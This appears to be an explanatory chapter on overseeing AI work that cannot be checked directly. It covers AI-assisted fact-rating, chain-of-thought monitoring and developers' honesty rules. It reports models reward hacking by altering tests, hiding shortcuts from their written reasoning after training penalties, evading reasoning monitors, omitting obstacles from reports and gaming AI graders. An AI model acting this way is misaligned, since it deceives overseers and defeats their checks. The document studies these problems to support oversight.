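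Developers can replace human raters with AI ones, but a model may then learn to produce what the AI rates highly. The same blogger, thezvi, thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing such output, which may differ from what the user wanted (*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). This is one commentator's impression, not an experiment, but it is what one would expect if the grader had blind spots.

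### Helping people rate AI answers

A different approach is to have AI help the human raters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters recruited online judged the factual accuracy of 1,918 individual sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The researchers already had high-quality labels for every sentence.

The researchers also built an AI system to do the same job. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, taking the most common verdict as its answer and the share of usable runs that gave this verdict as its confidence. The system was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for an individual rater and 80.6 per cent for the majority of several raters.

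The raters were still better on 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower. The raters' majority was right on 71.3 per cent of them and the AI on 60.5 per cent. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The work was divided as in the earlier example of ordinary and unusual scans, except that here the sentences were sorted by the AI's confidence. This approach depends on the AI's confidence falling when it is more likely to be wrong.

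Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work. The table shows how the main versions affected raters on the 280 difficult sentences, compared with raters who had no help.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear effect |
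| The verdict alone | More accurate | No clear effect |
| The verdict and the AI's confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and the verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two full arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Raters who saw the AI's quotations, reasoning and verdict together were right on about 85 per cent of the sentences that the AI judged correctly. But on the sentences it judged incorrectly, they did worse than raters working alone, so they over-relied on it in the outcome sense. Also showing them the AI's confidence did not prevent this, even though the confidence figures were fairly accurate and there was a warning on the screen that the verdict might be wrong.

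Only the search results and quotations clearly improved accuracy overall. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, they raised raters' accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. When it was wrong, raters' accuracy was about the same with this material as without help (64.0 compared with 61.5 per cent). The AI had found useful evidence even when it drew the wrong conclusion from it, and raters could read that evidence themselves. This fits Fok and Weld's account of when explanations help.

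The same system wrote both contrasting arguments, one claiming that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Showing raters both arguments did not cause the over-reliance that a single full argument did, but it also did not help them when the AI was right. Raters may have ignored the arguments, because this version was twice as long as the next longest. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue for both sides, so a better-designed debate might help more.

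With quotations and a majority vote among several raters, combined accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent, leaving about 167 errors in the 1,918 sentences instead of the AI's 236. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The quotations no longer made a clear difference on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full work with its verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate overall.

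The study shows that people can improve on an AI that is better than they are, but its conditions were favourable. Anyone can look up a fact, and people were still ahead on the 280 sentences. The researchers also chose and tested the 62 per cent threshold on the same sentences, so it might work less well on new ones. Jain and colleagues expect such research to become harder as AI improves, because experts will be less able to supply correct answers to compare against.

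### The AI's own account of its work

When a reviewer can't check an answer, she can read the AI's own account of how it reached that answer. This may be its step-by-step reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, or a report it writes at the end of a long task. Either could show that the model skipped a test or guessed a figure, which she might never discover from the result.

A model's written reasoning reveals some misconduct. *CoT Monitoring*, which OpenAI published in 2025, examined "reward hacking", in which a model gets credit for a task through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. A second model monitored for reward hacking during training and detected it much better when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs.

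However, a model's reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes an experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who put hints that pointed to wrong answers into multiple-choice questions. The hints swayed the models, but the models often did not mention them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found that models sometimes used subtly faulty logic to make a speculative answer to a hard mathematics problem look rigorously proven. A reviewer who could not solve the problem would find the faults especially hard to notice. The study also found that models rationalised answers to ordinary questions after the fact, at rates from 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini down to 0.04 per cent for the best model tested.

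Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's finding that words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model had largely stopped taking shortcuts.

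The model's solutions showed no sign that it was taking fewer shortcuts. Features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common during the run, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the model's reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore seems to have taught the model to mention shortcuts less often.

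Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 10 per cent of its tasks and never reports one it didn't take. If it fails to report 11.2 per cent of its shortcuts, a task with no reported shortcut still has about a 1.2 per cent chance of containing one. If it fails to report 36.4 per cent, the chance is about 3.9 per cent. Reading the reasoning helps in both cases, but the reviewer doesn't know which rate applies to her model. She can treat a reported shortcut as strong evidence that the model took one, but the lack of a report is much weaker evidence that it didn't.

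According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training its models directly against the systems that monitor their reasoning. The review concludes that Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is readable by default, and that the model can often evade monitoring when it has a motive, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests.

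thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A manager who cannot read code can still ask sensible questions about an obstacle, such as whether a missing data file matters to customers. If the report omits the obstacle, she misses one of the few parts of the work that her experience could have helped her judge.

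### What developers ask of models' reports

Anthropic's constitution, its 2026 statement of how Claude should behave, says that Claude may work too fast and too skilfully for people to follow, so it may need to take active steps to make its work possible to oversee. The constitution also says that Claude should work carefully even when nobody will check, and be honest about what it did and did not do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made. Claude may explore ideas in its reasoning, but that reasoning should reflect what really drives its behaviour.

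Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, the company's models should be open about what they know, how confident they are and what they do, especially where something might surprise the user or matter to her. They should express uncertainty when it would affect what she does. The Model Spec generally ranks a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome, below a hedged wrong answer or no answer. This is the right order for a reviewer who can't check the answer, because an admission of doubt at least shows her where to seek help.

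Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. Under the draft, a model should fail rather than get around the rules, and should accept being shut down. When the draft was published, Microsoft had not yet used it in training. Google has trained Gemini 4 Argon to report negative results honestly and to stop and ask for human confirmation, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

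These documents set out what developers want, but models do not always comply. GPT-6.2's omissions occurred even though the Model Spec calls for openness. A model can also follow the rules and still be wrong, because it can honestly report only what it has noticed. A sincere human expert has the same limitation, which is why Lange wants a source's reliability tested as well.

It is also hard to train models to report honestly on work that nobody can check. To reward an honest report, a developer has to know what the model did and whether its stated confidence was justified. Developers can find this out for a program with thorough tests, but much less easily for a ten-year strategy. They can train honesty on tasks they can check and hope that it carries over to those they can't. Organisations can partly test this by giving a model tasks they already know the answers to and comparing its reports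 with what happened. If answers that the model calls 90 per cent certain are right only 70 per cent of the time, reviewers should trust its confidence less on the tasks they can't check.
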